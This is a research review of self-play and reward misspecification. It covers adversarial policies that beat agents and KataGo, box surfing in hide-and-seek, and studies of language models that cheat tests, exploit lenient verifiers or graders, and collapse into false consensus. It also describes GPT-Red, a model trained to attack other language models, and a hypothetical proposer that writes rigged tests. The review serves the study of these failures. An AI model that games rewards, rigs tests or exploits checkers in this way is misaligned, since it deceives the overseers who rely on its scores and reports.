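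In *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1*, Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose pit stops, tyres and energy use in simulated races. In each race, the learning agent faced an opponent picked at random from the top-ranked past agents, so that it would not overfit to a single opponent.

However, past copies all come from one training run and may share the same weaknesses. The fourth choice is to train several agents together from different random starting points, in the hope that they will learn to behave differently. Bansal and colleagues trained three sumo policies this way and compared the best of them with the best of three trained separately. Training together helped the humanoids a lot but made little difference to the four-legged agents, perhaps because they behaved much the same in every run.

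### Exploiting the opponent instead of the environment

A neural network may have many more flaws than the rules of a game, and some take little training to find. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for such flaws in Bansal and colleagues' agents, which had already trained against random past versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. They froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it for 20 million steps.

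In the blocking game, where one humanoid tries to stop another from crossing a line, the adversary lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up. The runner fell over without the adversary touching it. The adversary won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker.

To find out why the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of it with a fixed, ordinary position. The blinded runner won 99 per cent of its games against the adversary, though it did worse than before against a normal blocker. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner saw rather than through a flaw in the physics. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough, since opponents that moved at random or did nothing won less than 1 per cent of these games.

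The rules played a part. Bansal and colleagues gave no reward to a blocker that ended the match on the ground, but Gleave and colleagues counted stopping the runner as a win in any case, which made lying down more attractive. Still, lying down would not have stopped a competent runner, so the main flaw was in the runner.

In sumo, a wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other opponents, the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, fewer than ordinary trained wrestlers won.

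In the blocking game, training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 per cent to about 10. But the runner still had other weaknesses. When Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against the improved runner, it learned to lie down where the runner would trip over it, and it won at least as often as the first adversary had.

#### KataGo and the scoring rule

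In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses of this kind in a much stronger agent, the Go program KataGo. They expected self-play to have removed the exploits that were easy to find, so they trained adversaries specifically to beat frozen versions of the program.

Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, choosing moves without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary secured a small corner of the board and scattered weak stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo could easily have captured those stones, but it passed before doing so. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game.

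The result depended on the scoring rule. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win. Wang and colleagues used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board without removing dead stones, so KataGo got no points for the area containing the adversary's stones, and the adversary got points for its corner.

The adversary mainly exploited a weakness in KataGo, and the scoring rule turned that weakness into a defeat. KataGo had trained under variants of these rules, its network received the current rules as an input, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make it play more like a person. The rule also worked as intended, since it requires players to capture such stones before they pass. A different scoring rule would have stopped the exploit, but so did a change to KataGo. The adversary lost all 1,000 test games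 when the researchers prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the repaired program. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the ring. This method does not depend on any peculiarity of scoring. It won 95.7 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that searched enough to be much stronger than the best human players. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, which is good evidence that they exploit flaws in KataGo and not in the rules of Go, because a loophole in the rules should help against amateurs as well.

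KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of the program's self-play games from positions where the ring trick was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning against the new versions. After more training, it won 47 per cent of games against one of them with a slightly different form of the trick. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that newly trained adversaries won 65 per cent of games against a version from December 2023 and 56 per cent against one from May 2024 that was searching far more deeply.

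The repair for the passing trick, which usually stopped KataGo from passing, created a new weakness. Passing is sometimes the right move in Go, because playing in a certain corner would lose stones. Another adversary learned to set up such positions repeatedly against the repaired KataGo, but it lost to the unrepaired program.

These tests show that self-play can leave an agent with serious weaknesses if none of its training opponents exploits them. All the opponents in the tests were frozen, so the results do not show how two rivals would affect each other if both were learning.

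#### When self-play looks balanced

Two learning rivals can also become so specialized against each other that they play badly against anyone else. *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) describes a game in which two agents move around a 10-by-10 grid, painting the tiles they stand on. An agent can also lock a tile so that its rival can't repaint it. The agent with more tiles after 250 steps wins.

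After 8,000 episodes of self-play, one of the agents won 73.5 per cent of games against a player that chose its moves at random, but after 12,000 episodes it won only 21.6 per cent. Its win rate against the other agent stayed near 50 per cent throughout, because the two were adapting to each other at about the same pace.

Singh then replaced the learning rival with a random player in 20 per cent of episodes. Across ten runs of 12,000 episodes, the agents won an average of 77.1 per cent of games against a random player, with a range of 55.7 to 93.9 per cent. The improvement is large, but it is limited evidence of a general benefit because the earlier collapse seems to come from a single run and the test opponent was the same kind of player that Singh had added to the training. Adding random opponents did not prevent overfitting in another run, which did not put the network's inputs on a common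 scale. That agent had won nearly all its recent self-play games by episode 8,400 but ended with 12.6 per cent against a random player.

The agents had apparently learned habits that worked against one partner but were useless or harmful against a player with different habits. None of this involved a loophole in the environment.

### An example with three opponents

Suppose an agent can learn one of three strategies and may meet opponents A, B and C. In this invented example, a trick that exploits one of A's habits wins 95 per cent of games against A but only 20 per cent against B or C. A loophole in the environment wins 70 per cent against each opponent, and skilled fair play wins 60 per cent. The table shows how often each strategy wins against different mixes of opponents.

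| Strategy | A only | Equal mix | Equal mix after B learns a defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trick against A | 95% | 45% | 45% |
| Environment loophole | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Fair skill | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Against A alone, the agent should learn the trick. Against an equal mix of the three opponents, the trick wins only (95 + 20 + 20)/3, or 45 per cent, so the loophole becomes the best choice even though it works no better than before. If B then learns to hold the loophole to 10 per cent, the loophole's average falls to (70 + 10 + 70)/3, or 50 per cent, and fair skill becomes the best choice.

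If the mix is unequal and A makes up a fraction a of the opponents, the trick wins 20 + 75a per cent of games. It wins more often than the undefended loophole only when a is more than two thirds. An agent that plays mainly against its latest rival may therefore keep using a narrow trick even if its developers have added a few older opponents.

A large pool of opponents can also keep a loophole worth using after some of them have learned to defend against it. If a fraction d of the pool has the defence, the loophole wins 70 − 60d per cent of the time, which beats fair skill as long as d is less than one sixth. With nine opponents, one defender would not be enough. The problem is worse in pools of past copies, because old copies no longer learn. In hide-and-seek, hiders from before the box-locking stage would keep leaving boxes loose, and seekers could keep surfing on them for as long as those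 hiders stayed in the pool.

Weighted sampling changes this. In the same example with three opponents, where B can defend, the drone formula can be used with the win rate in place of ρ. If the agent relies on the loophole, A and C get weights of 0.09 each and B gets 0.81, so the agent meets B in about 82 per cent of games. Its win rate then falls to about 21 per cent. One opponent with a good defence could be enough to make the agent abandon the loophole. If no opponent has a defence, however, the weights are equal and the agent still wins 70 per cent of its games.

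### Comparing the example with experiments

The experiments support the first step, that a single opponent encourages narrow tricks. Kneeling worked best against one sumo wrestler, and the adversaries that beat KataGo lost to amateurs. There is less support for the idea that a varied pool makes such tricks not worth learning, because the example assumes that the agent uses the same strategy against everyone. An agent that can recognize its opponent could learn a separate trick for each one. If each trick won 95 per cent of games against its target, the agent would win 95 per cent overall and have no use for the loophole.

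*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to find weaknesses in other language models, so that the company could train later models to resist them. This attacker, also called GPT-Red, trained against many defenders, all of which were learning at the same time. A defender earned reward for resisting the attacker and completing its original task. The attacker earned reward only for successes that stayed within the rules.

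In preliminary experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled into a narrow range of methods. Adding many defenders, especially ones with different strengths, encouraged the attacker to study each one for its particular weaknesses. In an early run against nine frozen defenders, methods that succeeded against one did not always succeed against the other eight. Since these defenders were not learning, their variety alone may have been enough to make the attacker's methods more varied. The attacker could also try things out on a defender before submitting its final attempt, which a hide-and-seek agent can't do before a match.

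The rule about invalid attempts matters more for loopholes. Wallace and colleagues warn that an agent in this kind of training can cheat in many ways by changing things that a real attacker could not reach. They used ordinary programs and language models to check each attempt. In the example above, a check that always worked would cut the loophole's win rate from 70 per cent to zero against every opponent. Wallace and colleagues used the defenders to make the attacker's methods more varied, and their results cover that variety but do not show whether more defenders led to more cheating or less. It would be useful to compare the share of attempts that the checks rejected with one defender and with many.

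The example also assumes that the three opponents have different weaknesses, which may not be true of agents that learned in similar ways. Without further training, the adversary that used the ring trick won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs. But a Go expert among the researchers learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it to beat Leela Zero, and other people have since beaten several more programs with it. A pool of these programs would look varied, yet the ring trick could work against all of them, as a loophole would, and fixing one program would leave the others vulnerable.

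An exploit may also work against every opponent because the designers gave all of them the same incentive. In the drone experiment, evaders quickly learned to fly close to the arena walls, where the pursuers were reluctant to follow because they would lose reward for leaving the arena. Any pursuer trained with that penalty would have a reason to keep away from the walls, so adding more of them to the pool would probably not have helped. The researchers instead added a buffer zone along the walls and penalized only the evader for entering it. The exploit could count as a weakness in the opponents or a loophole in the environment, since a pursuer more willing to fly near the walls might also have ended it.

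Fieni and colleagues had a similar problem. They considered rewarding agents only for winning the race, but found that this encouraged the agents to focus on interfering with each other. So they added a reward at every lap for being ahead and a penalty for being behind, both in proportion to the time gap. As with the drones, the designers changed the incentives rather than relying on a better choice of opponents.

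Nobody seems to have measured whether more varied opponents lead agents to more environment loopholes or fewer. The studies above measured win rates, or the variety of an attacker's methods. To test the example, researchers could plant two loopholes in a game, one that opponents can learn to block and one that they cannot, and train agents with each of the four ways of choosing opponents. They would keep the amount of training and the variety of layouts the same. If the example is right, agents should keep using the blockable loophole longest when most of their opponents are old copies that never learned the defence, and should give it up soonest when weighted sampling keeps matching them with an opponent that has learned it.

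## Training scale, episode counts and environment variety

Self-play runs tend to be very long. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, the seekers began surfing on boxes after about 380 million episodes, and few researchers train a lone agent for nearly that many. So a loophole that turns up in a self-play run may result more from the number of episodes than from the opponents.

### The chance of at least one discovery

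Suppose an agent has the same small chance q of stumbling on a loophole in every episode. The chance that it misses the loophole in all of N episodes is (1 − q)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one discovery is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If the chance of discovering a loophole were one in 100 million per episode, an invented figure, the chance of discovering it within 25 million episodes, about when OpenAI's hiders began to build forts, would be 22 per cent. It would be 73 per cent within 132.3 million episodes and 98 per cent within 380 million. The calculation doesn't involve an opponent, so researchers who compared a lone agent trained for 25 million episodes with self-play agents trained for 380 million would see a large difference even if competition had no effect.

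When q is this small, the result depends almost entirely on the product qN. Making a loophole ten times easier to find by chance has about the same effect as training for ten times as long. Competition might raise q and longer training raises N, so if a finished run contains an exploit, we can't tell from that alone which of the two was responsible.

### Why the chance per episode changes

The formula assumes that q is constant, but seekers had little use for surfing until the hiders had built forts and locked the ramps away. When q varies, the sum of q over all episodes replaces qN.

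Suppose q is one in 10 billion until the hiders lock the ramps at episode 110 million, and one in 100 million from then on. By episode 380 million the sum is about 2.71, which gives a 93 per cent chance of a discovery. If the hiders never locked the ramps, the chance by then would be about 4 per cent, and reaching 93 per cent would take some 27 billion episodes. On these numbers, longer training could replace the arms race, but only with about 70 times as many episodes.

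The value of q can also fall, because training makes successful actions more probable and odd ones rarer. An agent that has settled on one behaviour therefore tries fewer new things. If q started at one in 100 million and halved every 50 million episodes, the total chance of a discovery would stay below about 51 per cent however long training lasted. A rival could prevent this decline by repeatedly making the agent's current strategy fail, which extra episodes alone could not do. Nobody has measured q in hide-and-seek, but Baker and colleagues trained their novelty-seeking agents until their patterns of movement stopped changing, so more episodes would probably have added little to those runs.

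### From one stumble to a habit

A single success changes a neural network only slightly, so the agent has to repeat the trick, and earn reward for it, before it becomes a habit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* measured how many repetitions this took when a language model answered mathematics problems for another model to judge. The experimenters calculated each trick's exposure, the number of times per training step that the trick could be expected to earn reward:

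answers per step × share of answers that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts.

With 256 answers per step, a trick that the model used 2 per cent of the time and the judge accepted half the time would have an exposure of 2.56 accepted uses per step. In the main runs, a trick earned reward 234 to 804 times before the model's use of it clearly rose. The wait before this rise was roughly inversely proportional to the trick's exposure, and no trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps of training.

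Only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers used these tricks before training, so the experimenters had to make them more common by mixing examples into an earlier stage of training. In one run without those examples, the model produced 5 such answers in 76,800 and never came to rely on them. Someone who recorded only first occurrences might have counted that run as a discovery.

An agent is much less likely to learn a behaviour if it must discover it several times. With q at one in 100 million, an agent would make an average of 3.8 discoveries in 380 million episodes. If it needed ten to learn the behaviour, and q did not rise in the meantime, its chance of success would be about 0.6 per cent, compared with 98 per cent if one discovery were enough. The number ten is invented, and the real threshold for a game-playing agent is unknown. A seeker might need fewer repetitions than a language model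 that gets one reward per answer, because surfing can earn reward at many time steps in a single episode.

In practice q does rise, because each rewarded success makes the next one more likely. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this feedback takes over. Their theory covers one model learning from a fixed checker. Let h be the share of accepted answers that are really wrong. In simplified notation, h grows whenever

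L + hD > 0.

D measures the distance between the changes to the network that would favour wrong accepted answers and those that would favour correct ones, and is never negative. L is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also pushes the network towards the wrong accepted answers, and negative if it pushes the network away from them. With L at −0.02 and D at 1, wrong answers would die out if they made up less than 2 per cent of accepted answers, and spread if they made up more. This feedback does not require an opponent. L and D change during training, so the threshold moves, and the theory leaves out random variation in which answers the model produces.

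Roth and colleagues saw a similar pattern without further training. A language model that kept a memory from one game to the next tended to continue cheating once it had started.

### How much training hide-and-seek needed

Baker and colleagues report that their standard set-up needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion time steps, to reach the ramp defence, although their rough timeline places that stage nearer 110 million episodes. Reaching it took 34 hours with a network of 1.6 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has.

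They also varied the batch size, the amount of experience used for each adjustment of the network. The standard batch held 64,000 chunks of ten time steps each. Agents trained on batches of 32,000 needed only slightly more episodes to reach the ramp defence, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 training never converged. This is probably because a small batch gives a noisy estimate of which actions helped. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so cutting the batch from 64,000 to 16,000 doubles it, which can obscure the effect of a rare success. The researchers did not test this explanation.

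The agents' progress also depended on the information the critic received. The critic was a second network that estimated during training how much reward each agent could expect. In the standard set-up, it had information about the whole arena, including things the agents couldn't see. When the researchers limited it to what the agents could see, the seekers still learned to use ramps, but with the same amount of computation the hiders never learned to defend against them.

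These comparisons stop at the ramp defence, so they don't show how batch size or the critic affects surfing.

The food protection game normally penalized hiders for going near the outer wall once the seekers could move, and the hiders needed about 70 billion samples to learn to trap the seekers. They learned the trap after 35 billion samples without the penalty, and after 140 billion when the penalty applied throughout the episode. If the researchers had stopped training at 50 billion samples in all three versions, they might have wrongly concluded that the penalty prevented the trap rather than delaying it.

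Another variant gave hiders a food pellet that reappeared at a new spot in a central square whenever they ate it. To keep eating safely, they had to build a fort around the whole square. They learned to do this after about 15 billion samples when the square was a sixth as wide as the play area. Widening it to a fifth tripled the training needed, to 45 billion samples. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

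### Environment variety

Researchers usually vary the layout so that agents learn skills that work in more than one layout. In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues removed sources of variety while keeping the batch size constant, and found that variety also affected how far the arms race progressed.

| Players per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
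| 1–3 | 3–9 | Varied | Varied | Varied | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Varied | Varied | Varied | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Varied | Varied | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Varied | Varied | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Varied | Varied | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Varied | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

Agents still learned to surf when the researchers fixed the team size and the number and shape of the boxes, as long as the walls kept changing. Without walls, the arms race stopped at the ramp defence, or at the second stage if each team had only one player.

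In two of the settings that stopped at the second stage, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields. The researchers count leaving the play area behind boxes as an exploit, but they don't say whether the hiders in these runs went that far. Less variety led to a cruder trick that needed no fort and appeared early in the arms race. Simplifying an environment to make it safer may only change which exploit the agents find.

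We can't tell from the table whether variety itself made the difference. Removing the walls makes the game more uniform, but it also takes away places to hide and something for hiders to build against. A better test would keep the walls but put them in the same place every time. The researchers' simpler arena comes close, since its inner walls are fixed and only the doors move. Agents there also went through four stages, but the arena has only two boxes and agents can't lock the ramp, so there is much less opportunity for surfing.

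Variety could make a discovery more likely by giving agents more situations to try. Suppose a loophole works in only one of ten possible layouts, where an agent has a one in 10 million chance of finding it in each episode. If every episode uses a random layout, the average chance per episode is one in 100 million, and 98 per cent of runs find the loophole within 380 million episodes. If each run keeps one random layout throughout, about 10 per cent of runs get the right layout and almost certainly find the loophole, much sooner, but the rest never do. Variety also makes the loophole harder to learn, because the agent can use it in only a tenth of its episodes.

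A lone agent can train in varied layouts as easily as competing agents can. If researchers trained self-play agents in randomly generated rooms and a lone agent in one fixed room, they could mistake the effect of varied rooms for an effect of competition.

### More powerful lone agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) provide the best early evidence that scale alone can lead to exploits. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards across four tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They separately measured how well the agents did what the designer wanted. None of the agents trained against a learning rival.

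In one traffic task, a learning system controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. It was supposed to shorten the average journey time, but its reward was the average speed of all vehicles. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, even though the stopped cars never completed their journeys.

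Making the network larger reduced the true score for five of the nine rewards. In four of those cases the drop was sudden, so tests on small networks would have given little warning. But when the Riverraid agent earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and scored more points. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

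Pan and colleagues also tested a Riverraid reward that penalized jerky movement too lightly. Making the network larger did not lower the true score, but longer training did. The flawed reward and the true score rose together at first, then the true score fell. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true score and left the flawed reward about the same. Different kinds of scaling therefore need not have the same effect.

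### Training time and model size in language models

More recent experiments on language models support the effect of training time, except when the grader was strong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and science questions, with another model grading each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share that three stronger judges all rejected. With a weak grader, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend.

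A training run that stops early can also look successful and miss a later rise in cheating. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a model to write programs and scored them with tests that the model could cheat. Its pass rate on a full set of tests peaked at 49 per cent near step 100, then fell to 12 per cent as cheating rose to nearly 65 per cent.

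In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a loophole by training two otherwise identical models with different checkers. The models had to infer a rule from examples, such as that trains with a red car go east. One checker also accepted a bare list of the eastbound trains, while the other renamed the trains so that a list would fail. The model with the weaker checker began to take the shortcut midway through training and then took it more and more, while the other hardly ever did. Shortcuts also increased with more computation after training, as GPT-5-mini took 0, 32 and 84 at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

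*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) is the exception. Small models learned to write programs, and their reward came from a standard set of about three tests per task, which let some wrong programs through. The share of rewarded programs that failed a much larger set of tests barely changed over 400 training steps, from 14.5 per cent in the first quarter to 15.2 per cent in the last. New runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no growth either, although for one of them the evidence was too weak to rule out a modest rise.

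In the 400-step runs, nearly half of the rewarded programs that failed the larger test set were actually wrong. Zhang attributed most of the other failures to causes such as defective tests and time limits. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and the models had already made many of the same mistakes before training. A wrong program that passed earned the same reward as a correct one, so training gave it little advantage. The seekers, by contrast, earned reward by surfing when their usual methods had stopped working. More training seems to increase exploitation mainly when the exploit earns more reward than what the agent would otherwise do. That condition can arise from a rival that blocks the agent's usual methods or from a hard task.

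The evidence on model size is much less consistent. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of wrongly credited criteria rose by about 25 points, as it had with 7 billion. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models exploited a flawed reward less. The models had to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images, and the reward favoured refusing too heavily. The rate of exploitation fell from 42.6 per cent with 2 billion parameters to 18.3 per cent with 32 billion. Even so, a judge rated 54.9 per cent of the largest model's answers worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning. A reward that also checked the content of the answer cut the largest model's rate to 11.9 per cent.

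A more capable model may also find the same loophole sooner without exploiting it more in the end. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), models that reasoned before answering exploited a deliberately fake reward earlier than models that didn't, but both kinds ended up exploiting it almost all the time. Comparing them after only a few steps would have shown a large difference that had almost disappeared by the end.

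*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks, and links reinforcement learning to substantially more cheating. This agrees with what Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found in four pairs of models. In both studies, cheating increased without a learning rival.

### What scale leaves to competition

Training scale can explain much of why surfing took 270 million episodes to appear, and why agents trained with small batches failed even though they had rivals. It doesn't explain why surfing was worth practising, which depended on the hiders building forts and locking ramps.

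One exploit can replace another without competition between agents, so a succession of exploits is not a reliable sign of competition either. In three of one set of four runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a second trick took hold 10 to 130 training steps after the first and had replaced it by the end of training, although the judge never changed. Once most answers used the first trick, another trick could spread only if the judge accepted it more often. In hide-and-seek, each new strategy became useful because the opposing team had changed its behavior, so competition is a more plausible cause of that sequence.

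Baker and colleagues expect that agents in their arena will probably never go beyond the six stages. They had earlier expected only four, so this forecast may also be wrong. If it is right, more competition and more episodes would both eventually stop producing new strategies in that arena.

Researchers could separate the two influences by saving both teams' policies throughout a self-play run and estimating q at each point. Surfing would be too rare to count at first, since a chance of one in 100 million would take hundreds of millions of test episodes to measure. They could instead count the steps leading up to it, such as how often a seeker drags a box to a locked ramp or climbs from the ramp onto the box. The arms race would be mostly responsible if those steps became common soon after the hiders changed strategy, while long training would be if they slowly became more common as the hiders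 stayed the same. Testing the saved seekers against older hiders would show how much of the increase depended on the seekers' current opponents.

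## Controlled evidence from self-play in language models

Researchers can separate some of these influences more easily in language models than in hide-and-seek. They can change the reward, the checker or the supply of tasks without changing the rest of the training. A run also takes hundreds of training steps instead of hundreds of millions of episodes.

### How proposer-solver training works

A proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and both learn from the results. One model often plays both roles, with different instructions for each. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained a model this way to predict what short Python programs print. Each training step had five parts:

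1. The proposer wrote a program and an input for it.
2. A computer ran the program. If the run succeeded, its output became the true answer.
3. A task filter admitted the task to the training pool or rejected it.
4. The solver took tasks from the pool and predicted the output of each one 16 times.
5. Both roles received rewards, and training made answers that earned more than their group's average more probable.

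The proposer's reward was 1 − a, where a is the share of eight further attempts that the solver got right. A task that the solver got right in two of the eight attempts earned the proposer 0.75. The solver did better when a was high, so the two roles had opposing incentives.

The checker and the task filter set the rules for the proposer and the solver, much as the physics engine does for the agents in hide-and-seek. A flaw in either can be exploited, like the movement rule that allowed box surfing. The solver can exploit a checker that accepts wrong answers, and the proposer can exploit a filter that admits tasks that are hard only because they have no proper answer.

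### Where the comparison with hide-and-seek fails

Many of these loops are only partly competitive. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a model to put bugs into real software and to repair them. A repair earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise, so a solver that succeeds in a share s of its attempts earns 2s − 1 on average. The proposer earns 1 − 1.8s if some attempts succeed and others fail, but −0.8 if all succeed or all fail. As long as s is strictly between 0 and 1, the two rewards add up to

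(2s − 1) + (1 − 1.8s) = 0.2s,

which is close to zero-sum. If every attempt fails, however, the solver earns −1 and the proposer −0.8, so both lose. Unlike a hider, this proposer has to leave its rival a chance.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SPELL*, used a reward that is less competitive still. Their model asks questions about long documents, answers them and judges the answers. If a share s of the answers succeeds, the questioner earns

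exp(−(s − 0.5)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6,

except that it earns nothing when all or none succeed. The reward is 1 when half the answers succeed and about 0.32 when a quarter do. If the answering role improves from a quarter to a half, both roles earn more.

A proposer also has a power that hiders lack, because it writes part of the rules. Wei and colleagues argue that a clever enough proposer could use this power to win without teaching the solver anything. Suppose it writes a test that passes at random with probability p, whatever the solver does. With eight attempts per bug, its expected reward is

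1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸,

where the last term is the chance that all eight attempts fail, multiplied by what that costs the proposer. The reward peaks at about 0.37, when p is roughly a quarter. The solver can't improve on a coin toss, so it learns nothing. Banning random tests would not be enough, since a test could base its verdict on the text of the solver's code, which varies from attempt to attempt. Even if the tests were out of reach, the proposer could hide the same trick in the software and scramble the code so that no solver could find it.

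Wei and colleagues describe this exploit in theory and do not report that their model used it. They contrast it with Go, where long self-play explores the consequences of rules that neither player can change. On their account, competition contributes to the exploit because the proposer benefits from writing a rigged test only if it gets more reward when the solver often fails. The exploit also requires a system that accepts rigged tests.

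### Seven configurations on two tasks

Pu and colleagues tested the separate effects of the reward and the task filter. They gave the solver one of two rewards. A solver checked against true answers earned 1 if its prediction matched the program's real output and 0 otherwise. A solver rewarded for agreement earned the share of the 16 predictions that matched its own, whether or not they were correct.

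The proposer always earned more when the solver failed. To succeed, the solver had to match the program's real output in some runs and the output the proposer had claimed in others.

The filter admitted a program to the pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without the filter, every task that the system could read went into the pool. All runs started from the same small 4-billion-parameter model and lasted up to 700 steps.

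The model had already been trained on a lot of Python, and some Python programs print different things on different runs. Pu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in a tiny language they invented, with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. An expression in it, such as MAX(ADD(x, 1), y), either has exactly one whole-number value or fails, for instance by dividing by zero. The table gives the final accuracy of each configuration. The model's starting accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

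| Filter | Proposer's reference answer | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On | True output | True answers | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True answers | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claim | True answers | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
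| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run with the filter learned, including those in which the solver never received a true answer, while every run without it ended far below the starting level. The models that collapsed also got worse at the related skills of working out a program's input from its output and writing code.

#### How agreement replaced accuracy

If a share p₁ of the solver's predictions gives one answer, p₂ gives another, and so on, the average agreement reward is

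p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Suppose that ten of 16 predictions are correct and the other six each give a different wrong answer. The average reward is then (10² + 6 × 1²)/16², or about 0.41. If all 16 give the same wrong answer, the average reward is 1. The solver can therefore earn the maximum by always settling on one answer, right or wrong. Every prediction in a group then earns the same reward, so none is above average and the rewards no longer provide a training signal.

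Without the filter, the solver was exploiting the flawed checker within about 200 steps in Python. The gap between its agreement reward and its true accuracy rose to about 1, the largest possible value.

The solvers that Pu and colleagues checked against true answers collapsed, but nothing in the results suggests that they had found a way to cheat. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on Python's random ordering of some data, on how it displays decimals, or on side effects. The "true" answer for such a program is whatever the computer happened to print on one run, which a solver can't learn to predict. This explains why the solver stopped improving. It explains less well why accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost nothing, since an uninformative reward might have left accuracy where it started.

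In the small language, solvers checked against true answers stayed close to their starting level even without the filter. Every expression that ran had one correct value, so the checker could not reward a wrong answer. Pu and colleagues say the language served as the filter. Only solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed in this language, which shows that their collapse did not depend on Python's peculiarities.

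The evidence that the filter helped models learn in the small language is weaker. With 150 test problems per run, each accuracy has a margin of error of about ±0.08, so the 0.58 of one unfiltered run is effectively the same as the 0.60 to 0.63 of the filtered runs. The fall to 0.18 is far too large to be sampling error. Pu and colleagues do not report how much the results would vary if they repeated a run.

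#### Why a better-informed proposer made things worse

Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster in Python when its proposer had access to true outputs than when the proposer relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded proposer paradox. They attribute it to the clean, well-defined programs that a proposer learns to write when it has access to true outputs. The solver can quickly settle on a shared answer to such programs, and because its reward doesn't depend on the true outputs, it reaches false consensus sooner.

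This explanation is hard to reconcile with the main result, because the filter also leaves the solver with only clean programs, yet it prevented the collapse. With both proposers, accuracy in Python ended close to zero, so the paradox concerns only speed. In the small language, the better-informed proposer's solver ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. The two proposers were equally competitive but differed in the information behind their rewards, so the paradox doesn't show that more rivalry leads to faster collapse.

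#### A filter that leaks

Pu and colleagues also tested an imperfect filter, which admitted every valid Python program and a fraction ε (the leak rate) of the failed ones. The solver earned reward for agreement, and the proposer used its own claimed outputs.

At a leak rate of 5 per cent, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20 per cent, but fell to 0.004 at 40 per cent. An average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting level at 40 per cent, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed this drop.

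Training with a strict filter first did not protect the model from a later leak. When Pu and colleagues switched to a 5 per cent leak after 150 steps, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that kept the strict filter. A 5 per cent leak present from the start caused a smaller loss, which suggests that results can vary a good deal between single runs.

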